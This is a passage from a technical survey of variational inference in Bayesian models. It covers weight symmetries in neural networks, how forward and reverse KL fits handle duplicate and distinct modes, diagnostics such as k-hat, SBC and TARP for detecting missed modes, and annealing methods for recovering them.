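Reordering the units leaves the sum unchanged. Flipping the signs of $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ together also leaves it unchanged, because $\tanh(-u)=-\tanh(u)$. The ten units have $10!$ orders and $2^{10}$ combinations of signs, which makes about 3.7 billion equivalent settings. The usual Gaussian prior gives them all the same density, so the posterior does too. For networks with several hidden layers, *Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of permutations as the product of the factorials of the layer widths.

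The symmetries depend on the activation function. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so it has no sign symmetry. But multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.

If $q$ matches one of $N$ equal, well-separated copies of a mode exactly and puts no mass on the others, the reverse KL is $\log N$. For the ten-unit network this is 22 nats, even though $q$ gives the same predictions as the full posterior.

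Suppose the posterior contains two different functions, with weights of 98% and 2%, and each has 3.7 billion copies. If $q$ covers only one copy of the first function, the missing copies add 22 nats to the reverse KL and the missing function adds 0.02. Covering a second copy of the first function would lower the divergence by 0.69 nats without changing any prediction, while covering one copy of the missing function, with 2% of $q$'s mass, would lower it by only 0.02 nats.

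### Forward KL on a network with 32 hidden units

Mittal and colleagues trained inference networks, using either direction of KL, to output a posterior over the weights of a small neural network. In one task, the small network had one input and a single layer of 32 tanh units, so about $10^{45}$ settings of its weights compute the same function. They drew its true weights from a standard Gaussian prior and simulated 64 to 128 observations with a noise variance of 0.25. For each of 100 test datasets, they drew 25 sets of weights from $q$ and averaged the squared prediction errors of the individual draws.

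The table compares this task with a ReLU version and with two-dimensional mixture models. The error for the mixtures is the squared distance from an observation to the nearest estimated centre, so numbers are comparable only within a row. All the fits shown used a transformer as the inference network.

| Model | Permutation and sign copies | Draws from the prior | Forward KL, Gaussian | Forward KL, flow | Reverse KL, Gaussian | Reverse KL, flow |
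|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 2 clusters | 2 | 1.89 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Mixture, 5 clusters | 120 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 32 ReLU units | $3\times10^{35}$ | 65.9 | 49.7 | 16.1 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 32 tanh units | $10^{45}$ | 31.4 | 31.4 | 10.4 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

With tanh units, the forward-KL Gaussian predicted no better than weights drawn from the prior. The sign symmetry explains much of this. Suppose the true function is $2\tanh(x)$. A single unit $a\tanh(bx)$ can represent it with either $a=2$, $b=1$ or $a=-2$, $b=-1$, so each weight averages zero across the two solutions. An independent Gaussian with these means gives $a$ and $b$ opposite signs half the time, which makes the curve slope the wrong way.

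The same happens for every hidden unit in a larger network. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sign symmetry makes the posterior mean of each affected weight exactly zero. An independent Gaussian fitted by forward KL can then carry information only in its variances, and these may also be close to the prior's. In a linear network with $M$ hidden units, Kobialka and colleagues find that the difference between a weight's posterior and prior variances shrinks as $1/M^2$. The information about the function is in the relations between weights. When they sampled the posteriors of larger networks, many individual weights had distributions like the prior, but strong correlations between weights remained.

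The ReLU result fits this explanation. Permutation symmetry means all 32 units must have the same average weights, but without a sign symmetry these averages need not be zero. The forward-KL Gaussian did somewhat better than the prior, with an error of 49.7 compared with 65.9 for the prior.

The forward-KL error is higher when measured on each draw separately than it would be for the average prediction. Draws from the prior average to zero everywhere, which would give an error of about 16 on the tanh task. That is still nearly 40 times the error of the reverse-KL fits, which can settle on one of the duplicate modes and so represent a definite function.

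A normalizing flow was enough for two label-switched copies. In that case, Mittal and colleagues saw the labels switch between draws from the forward-KL fit but not between draws from the reverse-KL fit. With 120 copies, the flow recovered only part of the loss. On the tanh network, the result also depended on the inference network, and one architecture had an error of 31.8 even with a flow.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is the better objective for predictive problems. Their results support this for models with many duplicate modes, but provide little evidence about whether reverse KL drops distinct functions. Putting all of $q$ on one well-chosen function minimizes the average error of individual draws, so this measure does not penalize overconfidence.

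Reverse KL also did poorly on a harder task, with 25 inputs and two layers of tanh units. Five of the six fits had an error of about 25.9, while predicting zero everywhere would give about 26 and draws from the prior gave 52.6.

### Distances between weights

Mittal and colleagues also compared $q$ with MCMC samples using the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of samples has to move to match the other. For the one-input ReLU network, this distance was 11.1 for the forward-KL Gaussian, 11.4 for the reverse-KL Gaussian and 11.2 for the prior. The forward-KL Gaussian was slightly closer to the MCMC samples than the reverse-KL Gaussian, even though its prediction error was more than a hundred times as large.

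Duplicate modes are a likely explanation. If the MCMC samples come from a few of the $10^{35}$ copies and $q$ is concentrated on another, the distance is large even if both represent the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle that a quantity which changes under a symmetry is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function they compute.

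### How duplicates can harm reverse-KL fits

Settling on one copy is harmless for predictions, but the 22 nats it costs can affect which fit the optimizer prefers. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, compare a mean-field fit $q_0$ with $q_{\text{mix}}$, which spreads the same fit over all the equivalent settings. Under conditions that hold for permutations with the usual Gaussian priors, both explain the data equally well, and their ELBOs differ by

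$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q_{\text{mix}})-\mathrm{ELBO}(q_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q_{\text{mix}}).$$

They call this the invariance gap. It is $\log N$ if the copies are well separated, but zero if $q_0$ equals the prior, because the prior already gives every copy equal probability. Suppose a good fit to the ten-unit network that covers every copy has an ELBO 15 nats above the prior's. If the fit covers only one copy, its ELBO is 7 nats below the prior's, so maximizing the ELBO favors the prior, which ignores the data.

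More data can outweigh the invariance gap, but a wider network makes the gap larger. Kurle and colleagues use an earlier result that bounds the KL from the best mean-field fit to the prior. With ten observations of size 1, a noise variance of 0.25, and a prior under which the network's output has variance 1, this KL is at most 40 nats, and the invariance gap cannot exceed it. A fit on a single isolated copy would have a gap of $\log N$, which is 42 nats for a network with 16 tanh units, so the best mean-field fit for that network cannot sit on a single isolated copy.

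When duplicate modes are close together, reverse KL can average over them, although it is known for choosing one. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) used reverse KL to fit a Gaussian to two equal peaks of unit variance, starting from one of the peaks. When the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fit moved to the midpoint and widened.

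This might be a reasonable compromise between distinct functions, but between duplicates it produces functions that fit the data badly. The data for their smallest network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, came from $\alpha|x|$. The two solutions are $(\alpha,-\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha,\alpha)$, and the network at their midpoint is zero everywhere. Gelberg and colleagues also prove that the nearest duplicate gets closer, relative to the size of the weights, as a one-layer network becomes wider. Intuitively, a wide layer is likely to contain two similar units, and swapping them hardly changes the weights.

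They remedy this by averaging $q$ over all permutations of the units during training. A draw from the averaged distribution is a draw from $q$ with its units shuffled, so the predictions are the same, but the ELBO is higher unless $q$ was already symmetric. Training on this higher ELBO no longer favors placing $q$ between copies of a mode.

Accuracy improved only slightly, from 95.43% to 95.55% for a network with 30 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, and by 0.03 percentage points with five units. One limitation is that the method estimates the average from a few random permutations. With 20 terms in the estimate, the correction for $q$ is at most $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, although it should be up to 75 nats when all the copies are separate. Random permutations also rarely include the nearby copies that cause the problem, and Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling those more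 often.

### Peaks that represent different functions

Deep ensembles provide evidence that the peaks are not all duplicates. If they were, one good copy would be enough. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting points.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared separate training runs on image classification. The weights from two runs were almost at right angles to each other, which permuting the hidden units alone could have caused. But the networks also labeled many of the same images differently, so they were not duplicates of the same function. Networks saved at different points in one run agreed on the labels much more often.

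Fort and colleagues then imitated single-peak approximations by sampling weights near those reached at the end of one training run. They sampled from two kinds of Gaussian, along random directions, and with dropout, which switches off random units. At a given accuracy, the sampled networks' predictions disagreed with the original network's less than those of independently trained networks did. This gap widened with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

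However, an ensemble is not a sample from the posterior, because functions appear in it as often as training finds them, and that frequency may not match their posterior weights. If training reaches a function in 2% of runs, five runs will miss it about 90% of the time. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), five is a common size because the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of networks, while each additional network helps less.

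Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied a two-layer network for which they could calculate the exact distribution of predictions. They restricted the inner weights to 200,000 randomly chosen settings and gave the final layer a Gaussian prior. Each setting then contributes one Gaussian to the distribution, with a mixture weight that has an exact formula. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably. With more inputs, and about as many observations as final-layer weights, often only one setting contributed noticeably.

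They also constructed 1,000 settings that had identical training error but were not related by permutation or rescaling. These settings gave clearly different predictions for the same new input, including when the random search had found only one important setting. Because the settings fit the training data equally well, the prior determined how much posterior weight each received.

Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between these predictions and leave a single broad peak, but they note that an approximation based on one good setting would still understate the uncertainty. Distinct functions also need not correspond to isolated peaks in the posterior over weights. Fort and colleagues cite earlier work that found continuous paths of low training loss between separately trained networks, along which the function changes.

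The number of functions that matter for ordinary predictions may still be modest. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a single MCMC chain stays in one permutation copy of the posterior. When Kobialka and colleagues combined chains from different starting points, prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, so good average predictions don't require visiting every copy. But prediction quality was averaged over test data, and a function with 2% of the posterior mass, or one that differs only on unusual inputs, would hardly affect that average.

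### Telling duplicates from distinct functions

One approach is to align the units before comparing weights. Suppose two networks each have two tanh units, with $(a,b,c)$ as follows:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | $(2,1,0)$ | $(-1,3,1)$ |
| Network 2 | $(1,-3,-1)$ | $(2,1,0)$ |

The two networks' parameters, treated as lists of six numbers, are 5.7 apart. Flipping the signs of the first unit in network 2 and then swapping that network's units reduces the distance to zero. For larger layers, one can calculate the distance between every pair of units, with and without a sign flip, and find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total squared distance. Standard algorithms do this without trying all 3.7 billion possibilities for a layer of ten units. Matching is harder with several hidden layers, because the best matching in one layer depends on the matching in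 the next. ReLU networks also need their weights rescaled to a common convention before matching.

Two networks can fail to align and still compute the same function. The function $2\tanh(x)$ can come from one unit with $a=2$ and another with $a=0$, or from two units with $a=1$, and no permutation or sign flip turns one set of weights into the other. Kobialka and colleagues describe a similar redundancy in ReLU networks, where a group of units can together compute what a single unit could.

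Comparing predictions avoids this difficulty. Duplicates agree on every input, so a single clear disagreement shows that two networks are distinct. The comparison has to include inputs away from the training data, because networks that fit the data well will usually agree near it. Agreement on a finite set of inputs is weaker evidence that two networks are duplicates, since they may differ elsewhere.

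Ordering constraints can also remove duplicates from the model. Requiring the cluster centres of a mixture to be in increasing order leaves one version of each solution, and sorting a network's hidden units by their biases removes the duplicates created by permuting them. These constraints also stop copies of one function from filling up a plausible set.

A more general solution is to define the posterior over functions, summing the probability of all weight settings that compute the same function. The KL divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights. In the example with two functions, it falls from 22.06 nats to 0.02, and the remaining 0.02 is entirely due to the missing function. Gelberg and colleagues cite methods that perform variational inference on functions directly. In practice, these methods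 have to compare predictions at a limited number of inputs, so they can still miss a function that differs only at other inputs.

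## Tests for whether an approximation has missed a mode

Comparing the predictions of two fits can show that they represent different functions, but usually there is only one fit, $q$, and nobody knows what it has left out. The available tests range from those that take little computation and use only samples from $q$ to those that take much more and need an independent set of posterior samples.

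Suppose the optimizer returns $q=\mathcal N(-4.95,1)$ for the earlier posterior $0.7\,\mathcal N(-5,1)+0.3\,\mathcal N(5,1)$. This $q$ nearly matches the heavier peak and omits the other 30% of the posterior.

### Why samples from $q$ are not enough

The importance weight of a draw is $w=p/q$. For this $q$, practically all of 10,000 draws have weights between 0.58 and 0.84, and their average is 0.70. The exact average of $w$ under $q$ is always 1. The missing 0.3 comes from the region near +5, where the weights are around $10^{21}$ but $q$ almost never produces a draw.

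An average $w$ of 0.70 would reveal the problem, but it can't be computed because $p(x)$ is unknown. The computable weight is $p(\theta,x)/q(\theta)$, which equals $w$ times $p(x)$. Removing the second peak from the model would change these weights by at most about one part in a million. Any test based only on draws from $q$ and the values of $p(\theta,x)$ at those draws therefore gives practically the same result whether or not the second peak exists.

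Whether a test can detect the second peak depends heavily on the distance between the peaks. If they were six standard deviations apart instead of ten, the second peak would at least double the weights of about 9 draws in 10,000, which a test might pick up. At ten standard deviations, it at least doubles the weight of only about one draw in five million.

### Pareto k-hat

A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same, and it falls towards one if a single weight dominates. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) introduced another summary, k-hat, which describes how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, use it to test variational approximations:

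1. Draw $S$ samples from $q$ and compute $p(\theta,x)/q(\theta)$ for each.
2. Keep the $M$ largest values, where $M$ is the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt S$. For 10,000 draws, $M$ is 300.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails, to these values. Its estimated shape parameter is k-hat.

A tail with shape $k>0$ has finite moments only up to order $1/k$, so the weights have infinite variance when $k$ is above 0.5. Yao and colleagues consider $q$ close enough to the posterior if k-hat is below 0.5, imperfect but usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. The upper threshold reflects how many draws importance sampling needs for a reliable estimate. That number grows roughly as $\exp(k/(1-k)^2)$, which is about 2,400 at $k=0.7$ and 485 million at $k=0.8$.

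When $p$ and $q$ are both Gaussian, $k=\max(0,\,1-r)$, where $r$ is the smallest ratio of variance under $q$ to variance under $p$ across all linear combinations of the variables. The reverse-KL fit to the two room temperatures gives their sum a tenth of its true variance, so it has $k=0.9$ and fails the test. The forward-KL fit has $k=0.47$ and passes, although it gives the difference between the temperatures ten times its true variance. k-hat therefore detects a $q$ whose tails are too light, but not one that is too wide.

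For the $q$ at −4.95, $k$ is zero and the effective sample size is 99.75% of the number of draws. By these measures, this fit is nearly perfect even though it missed 30% of the posterior, while a fit with the wrong correlation is unacceptable.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit with a similar example and call the test "local". They suggest that forward KL could reveal the second mode, and that it can be estimated by reweighting the draws from $q$. However, this estimate relies on the same draws, and here it is 0.001 nats when the true value is 14.2.

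They also argue that in practice a missing mode usually causes a misfit large enough for k-hat to detect. Their evidence is a model that classifies leukemia samples from 7,129 gene measurements on 72 patients. The mean-field fit missed one of a parameter's two modes, and k-hat was 9.8. But a mean-field fit to thousands of dependent parameters can have a high k-hat without missing any mode, so a high value doesn't show what went wrong.

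### k-hat in higher dimensions

*Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2021) measured how k-hat changes with the number of variables. In the most controlled experiment, the target was a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of variables, and $q$ was the best independent Gaussian. The researchers calculated the optimum exactly, so optimization errors did not affect the results. As the dimension rose from 1 to 50, k-hat grew rapidly for the forward-KL fit and stayed fairly stable for the reverse-KL fit.

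This difference comes from how the misfit is distributed, not from the exact $k$, which at 50 variables is 0.98 for reverse KL and 0.96 for forward KL. The reverse-KL fit is far too narrow in one direction, the sum of all the variables, and almost exactly right in the other 49. The forward-KL fit has twice the true variance in each of those 49 directions, and the errors add up. The standard deviation of $\log w$ under $q$ is about 0.7 nats for the reverse-KL fit and 5 nats for the forward-KL fit. With a spread of 5 nats, a few draws dominate any sample of realistic size, and k-hat can exceed 1 even though the exact $k$ cannot.

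Dhaka and colleagues concluded that reverse KL is the safer choice except for easy, low-dimensional posteriors, because forward KL is hard to estimate from samples of $q$. This is good advice for fitting a single peak. But the Gaussian target had only one peak, so the experiment doesn't show how often k-hat detects a missing one.

K-hat has had mixed results in later applications. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), a study of exploding stars, found no apparent relation between k-hat and the errors in its distance estimates. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) still uses the 0.7 threshold to decide which parts of an approximation are good enough.

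### Error bounds from the ELBO and CUBO

Neither a low k-hat nor a small KL divergence guarantees accurate means and variances. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, construct pairs of single-peaked distributions in which the true variance exceeds the fitted variance by an arbitrarily large factor, even though the reverse KL stays below 0.12 nats. They therefore bound the errors in the mean and variance directly.

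Their method combines the ELBO with an upper bound on $\log p(x)$, the CUBO:

$$\mathrm{CUBO}(q)=\tfrac12\log\mathbb E_q\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta,x)}{q(\theta)}\right)^2\right].$$

Twice the gap between the two bounds is an upper limit on a divergence from $p$ to $q$. The gap and the spread of $q$ together also limit the Wasserstein distance between $p$ and $q$, and therefore the error in the posterior mean.

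In a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients, k-hat was 0.34 for a mean-field fit with a large error in its covariance, while the new bounds correctly indicated a problem. But the bounds can be very loose. In one version of the eight-schools model, the bound on the Wasserstein distance was 15, while the actual error in the mean was 0.14.

The bounds are mathematically valid if one knows the CUBO exactly, but in practice one estimates it from draws of $q$. For the fit at −4.95, this makes a large difference:

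| Quantity | Estimate from draws of $q$ | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size per draw | 0.9975 | about $10^{-42}$ |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.001 | 14.2 |
| Twice the gap between CUBO and ELBO (nats) | 0.005 | 97 |

The estimated gap implies an error of at most 0.70 in the posterior mean, but the actual error is 2.95. Huggins and colleagues recommend checking k-hat before trusting the CUBO estimate, but k-hat is excellent here too.

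The ELBO alone is even less informative about a missing mode. It is mainly used to monitor the optimizer, and it can mislead there too. In a regression with 100 coefficients, Yao and colleagues stopped training when the relative change in the ELBO fell below a default threshold of 1%. The resulting approximation had a k-hat of 4.4, compared with about 0.6 under a much stricter stopping rule. k-hat could detect this problem because the fit was poor in the region that $q$ already covered.

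### Disagreement between restarts

A second fit from a different starting point can find a peak that the first fit missed. Yao and colleagues recommend starting points that are more spread out than the posterior is likely to be. If the two fits end in different places, at least one of them is incomplete.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If half of all starting points lead to each of two peaks, five runs will all end at the same peak about 6% of the time. If only 5% of starting points lead to the second peak, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. As with deep ensembles, the share of starting points that lead to a peak need not match its posterior weight. A narrow peak with most of the probability can be very hard to reach.

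Fits can also disagree because they are duplicates with different labels, or because one is at a peak with negligible weight. If each fit closely matches its own peak, the difference between their ELBOs approximates the log ratio of the peaks' weights, which shows whether one is negligible. In the example, the ELBOs differ by 0.85 nats, and $e^{0.85}$ is about 2.3, which matches the 7-to-3 ratio between the weights. If the fits are poor, the ELBO difference also depends on how well each one matches its peak.

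In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) give an example of a mode with negligible weight. They fitted a predator–prey model to records of hare and lynx pelts. The model's posteriors often have two modes. Most of the probability is in a narrow mode where the populations follow a regular cycle, and very little is in a broad mode where noise accounts for much of the variation. Some randomly started MCMC chains got stuck in the broad mode, so giving every chain equal weight would greatly exaggerate that mode's probability.

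### Simulation-based calibration

Restarts still have to find the missing peak by search. Simulated data avoid this, because each dataset comes with an exact posterior draw, the $\theta$ that generated it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use this in a test known as SBC:

1. Draw $\theta$ from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
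2. Fit $q$ to the simulated dataset and draw $L$ samples from it.
3. Count how many of the samples are below the true $\theta$. This count is the rank.
4. Repeat for many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If $q$ is always the exact posterior, every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely. A ∪-shaped histogram of the ranks means $q$ is too narrow on average, a ∩-shaped one means it is too wide, and a lopsided one means it is biased. When Talts and colleagues tested a standard variational method on a simple linear regression, the histogram showed a large bias in the slope.

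SBC easily detects a large mode that $q$ drops every time. In the model from the section on expectation propagation, the data depend only on $|\theta|$ and the posterior has two equal peaks. If $q$ always fits the positive peak, about half of the true values lie below every sample, so with $L=100$ about half of the ranks are 0, when only 1% should be.

A mode that appears only for certain datasets is much harder to detect. Suppose $q$ is exact for 99% of datasets, but for the other 1% it drops a mode on the right with 30% of the posterior weight. In 1,000 simulations, the highest rank should occur 9.9 times, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The error raises the expected count to 12.9, an increase of about one standard deviation, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 simulations the counts are 99 and 129, a difference of three standard deviations, but the test then requires 10,000 fits.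 A method could therefore pass a test with 1,000 simulations and still give a badly wrong posterior to a researcher whose real data are of the rare kind.

Errors can also cancel, as they can in expected coverage. Suppose that for half of all datasets, $q$ drops a mode with 5% of the weight but is otherwise exact. Its 95% regions for those datasets then contain the true value 90.25% of the time. If $q$ is too wide for the other half and its 95% regions there have 99.75% coverage, the average is exactly 95%. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) prove in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that whenever an incorrect distribution for a tested quantity passes SBC, its ranks are not uniform on some subset of datasets. Testing many subsets separately is rarely practical, since each has fewer simulations and more tests produce more false alarms.

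### Choosing what to rank

Researchers usually rank each parameter separately, which misses some errors in the joint posterior. In Minka's four-cell example, the forward-KL fit would pass SBC on each variable even though it puts weight on impossible pairs. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which reports SBC results from 999 simulations, notes that uniform ranks for individual parameters are necessary but not sufficient for a correct joint posterior.

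Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the likelihood of the data, computed at the true parameters and at each sample from $q$. This rank depends on all the parameters and on the data. In their experiments, it was the first quantity to show serious problems when $q$ ignored a correlation. Within a handful of simulations, it also detected a $q$ that always equalled the prior, an error that no test using the parameters alone can detect.

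Checking the ranks of the likelihood does not replace checking those of the parameters, though. In the model based on $|\theta|$, the likelihood is the same at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so its ranks stay uniform even when $q$ drops one of the peaks.

If the likelihood is available, one can record the size of each error as well as the rank. For each simulated dataset, the error is $\log[p(\theta,x)/q(\theta)]$ at the true $\theta$ minus its average over samples from $q$. The unknown $\log p(x)$ cancels, and the expected difference is the sum of the forward and reverse KL. Modrák and colleagues credit the idea of estimating this sum from simulated datasets to two earlier papers, by Grosse and colleagues and by Domke. If $q$ fits one peak and the true value is in another peak ten standard deviations away, the difference is about 49 nats. In the example where 1% of datasets have a missing mode,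 1,000 simulations would produce about three such values among many close to zero. These would be visible in a list of the largest differences but not in the histogram of ranks.

### Calibration for the observed data

Säilynoja and colleagues propose a version of SBC that focuses on the observed data. It draws $\theta$ from the approximate posterior instead of the prior, simulates data from this $\theta$, and refits the model to the observed and simulated data together. If the inference is correct, the ranks of $\theta$ among samples from the new fit are again uniform.

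The new version of SBC was tested on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, fitted by MCMC under two equivalent parameterizations. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations found no problem with either. The new version found errors in one parameterization when the observed data had large differences between groups and little noise within them, and in the other when the differences were small and there was a lot of noise. The sampler's diagnostics had also produced warnings, but those did not indicate the direction or size of the errors.

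This version can still miss a separated mode, because the values of $\theta$ come from the approximation under test. For the fit at −4.95, every $\theta$ would come from the left peak, and the additional data would usually favor that peak even more. If each new fit also found that peak and matched its shape, the ranks would be almost exactly uniform. A biased method can therefore remain consistent when more data arrive by repeatedly fitting the same peak, although Säilynoja and colleagues consider such consistency very unlikely. Starting each new fit from a random point would help, since some fits might then find the other peak.

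### Expected coverage and TARP

The coverage test that Hermans and colleagues used to expose overconfident inference networks is closely related to SBC. If $q$ drops one of two equal peaks for every dataset and matches the other, its smallest 95% regions contain the true parameters only 47.5% of the time. The test checks all the parameters together, but it requires the density of $q$, which is unavailable for some generative models.

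In *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) propose a test called TARP that needs only samples. For each simulated dataset, it picks a random reference point and computes the fraction of samples from $q$ that are closer to this point than the true $\theta$ is. If $q$ is correct, these fractions are uniform between 0 and 1. In an experiment with a position-dependent bias, TARP detected the error even though the smallest credible regions at each level had perfect coverage.

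The random choice of reference point affects whether the test detects a missing mode. If $q$ drops one of two equal peaks at −5 and 5, a reference point at 0 is equally far from both, so the fractions remain uniform. A reference point nearer to one peak produces far too many fractions of exactly 0 or 1.

Lemos and colleagues prove that $q$ must equal $p$ if coverage is correct for every way of choosing the reference point from the data. The proof assumes that $q$ has nonzero density wherever $p$ does. In practice, the test uses a finite number of simulations and reference points, so it can miss a rare mode just as SBC can. If the reference point is chosen without using the data, TARP cannot detect a $q$ that always equals the prior.

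*A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) plots expected coverage against the nominal level and interprets a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence. This is right when coverage is computed with the smallest region at each level. In TARP, however, an overconfident $q$ produces too many fractions near both 0 and 1, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

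### Comparison with a reference sample

The most direct test for the observed data compares $q$ with posterior samples obtained another way, usually from a long MCMC run. In the example, a single reference sample near +5 would be enough to reveal the missing mode, because $\log(p/q)$ is about 48 there, compared with about −0.36 for typical draws from $q$. The test therefore needs enough reference samples to include at least one from that mode.

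If a mode has weight $e$, then $n$ independent exact draws all miss it with probability $(1-e)^n$. This falls to 5% at about $n=3/e$. Estimating the mode's weight with a standard error of 20% takes about $25/e$ draws if the mode is rare:

| Weight of the mode | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | Draws to estimate its weight to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 58 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 |
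| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250,000 |

MCMC draws are not independent, and the usual corrections for this can fail when there are several modes. Suppose a chain starts in the heavier of two modes and leaves it on average once in 100,000 steps. A run of 100,000 steps then has a 37% chance of never visiting the other mode, whether that mode has 30% of the weight or 1%. The chain may still mix so well within the first mode that the standard formula gives an effective sample size in the tens of thousands. Running several chains from widely spread starting points is a better check, but it has the same weakness as restarting $q$.

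Tempered Monte Carlo reduces this problem by also running chains on flattened versions of the posterior, where they cross between modes more easily, and exchanging states between the chains. The exchanges preserve the correct weights in the long run. If even the chain on the flattest version rarely reaches a mode, the reference will probably miss that mode too.

A reference sample also shows how much an error affects predictions. Dhaka and colleagues used long MCMC runs as the reference for several standard models and compared predictions on held-out data. On a small dataset about dogs learning to avoid shocks, the log-likelihoods were almost identical, at −71.2 for the mean-field fit and −71.1 for MCMC. On a 90-parameter model of household radon, they were −353 and −234. Such averages can look good even when the approximation has missed a rare mode.

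## Recovering missed modes by annealing, mixtures and boosting

Some methods for recovering missed modes train first on a flattened version of the posterior, while others add components to $q$ or combine separate fits. A few can find a mode that no run has visited, but the rest can only keep or reweight modes already found.

### Two Gaussians fitted to two Gaussians

*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) studies a target in 512 dimensions with two Gaussian peaks, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Both peaks have variance 1 in every direction. Their centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance $R=3$ from it, so they are six standard deviations apart. The approximation $q$ is also a mixture of two Gaussians. Training adjusts the components' means and variances to minimize reverse KL, but keeps their weights at 0.5 and their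 means at distance 3 from the origin.

The two components moved to the same peak whether they started with variance 1 or wide enough to cover both peaks.

The reason is that narrow components hardly affect each other, so each mean simply moves to one of the peaks. Let $m$ be the position of a mean along the line between the peaks, scaled so that the heavier peak is at 1 and the lighter one at −1. A mean goes to the lighter peak only if it starts below

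$$m=-\frac{1}{2R^2}\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=-0.077 .$$

In 512 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given line, so the starting value of $m$ has a standard deviation of only 0.044. About 4% of means start below the boundary, and both components go to the heavier peak in about 92% of runs.

Covering both peaks is the better outcome here, but with equal weights it has the same reverse KL as covering only the heavier one. A $q$ with one component on each peak has a reverse KL of $\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}$, or 0.22 nats, and a $q$ with both components on the heavier peak has $-\log 0.8$, which is also 0.22. If training could adjust the weights, covering both peaks would bring the divergence to zero.

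### The critical distance

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro studied the same problem with fixed variances in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*. They found that below a critical value of $R$, training reaches both peaks from any starting point, provided that $q$ has the correct weights. Above that value, a collapsed fit becomes stable, and the outcome depends on the starting point. In a two-dimensional example with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, a normalizing flow kept both peaks at $R=2.5$ and lost one at $R=3.1$.

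If the weights are also trained, a component can lose nearly all its weight before it reaches the second peak. Its mean then moves very slowly, because the gradient for the mean is proportional to the weight. Below the critical distance, the component eventually recovers, but the recovery time grows roughly as $e^{R^2}$. Increasing $R$ from 2 to 3 would multiply the recovery time by about 150, so a run can appear to have converged long before it has.

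The critical distance fell as the dimension rose, for both Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows. Soletskyi and colleagues suggest restarting with new random seeds, which has a reasonable chance of working while the dimension is at most of order $R^4$, or 81 for $R=3$. In the 512-dimensional example, about 8% of starts put one mean on each side of the boundary, so a few dozen restarts would probably be enough. In 10,000 dimensions the boundary is almost eight standard deviations from zero, and restarts would almost never work.

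### Annealing the target

Temperature annealing starts training on an easier, tempered target $p_T$ proportional to $p^{1/T}$, then lowers the temperature $T$ to 1. Tempering a single Gaussian multiplies its variance by $T$. When $p$ has two peaks, tempering leaves them in place but makes the dip between them shallower. In the example, the density of $p$ halfway between the peaks is 1/72 of its value at the heavier peak. Tempering at $T=90$ raises this ratio to 95%.

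The loss that Fogliani and colleagues use is

$$T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_T)=T\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p]+\text{constant}.$$

The first term is $-T$ times the entropy of $q$. At a high temperature, this term dominates and pushes the two means apart, because a mixture has more entropy when its components are separate. The second term pulls each component towards a peak.

The temperature started at $T=10R^2=90$ and fell by a constant percentage per step until it was 1 after 25 time units, or 500 steps. This time the components reached both peaks.

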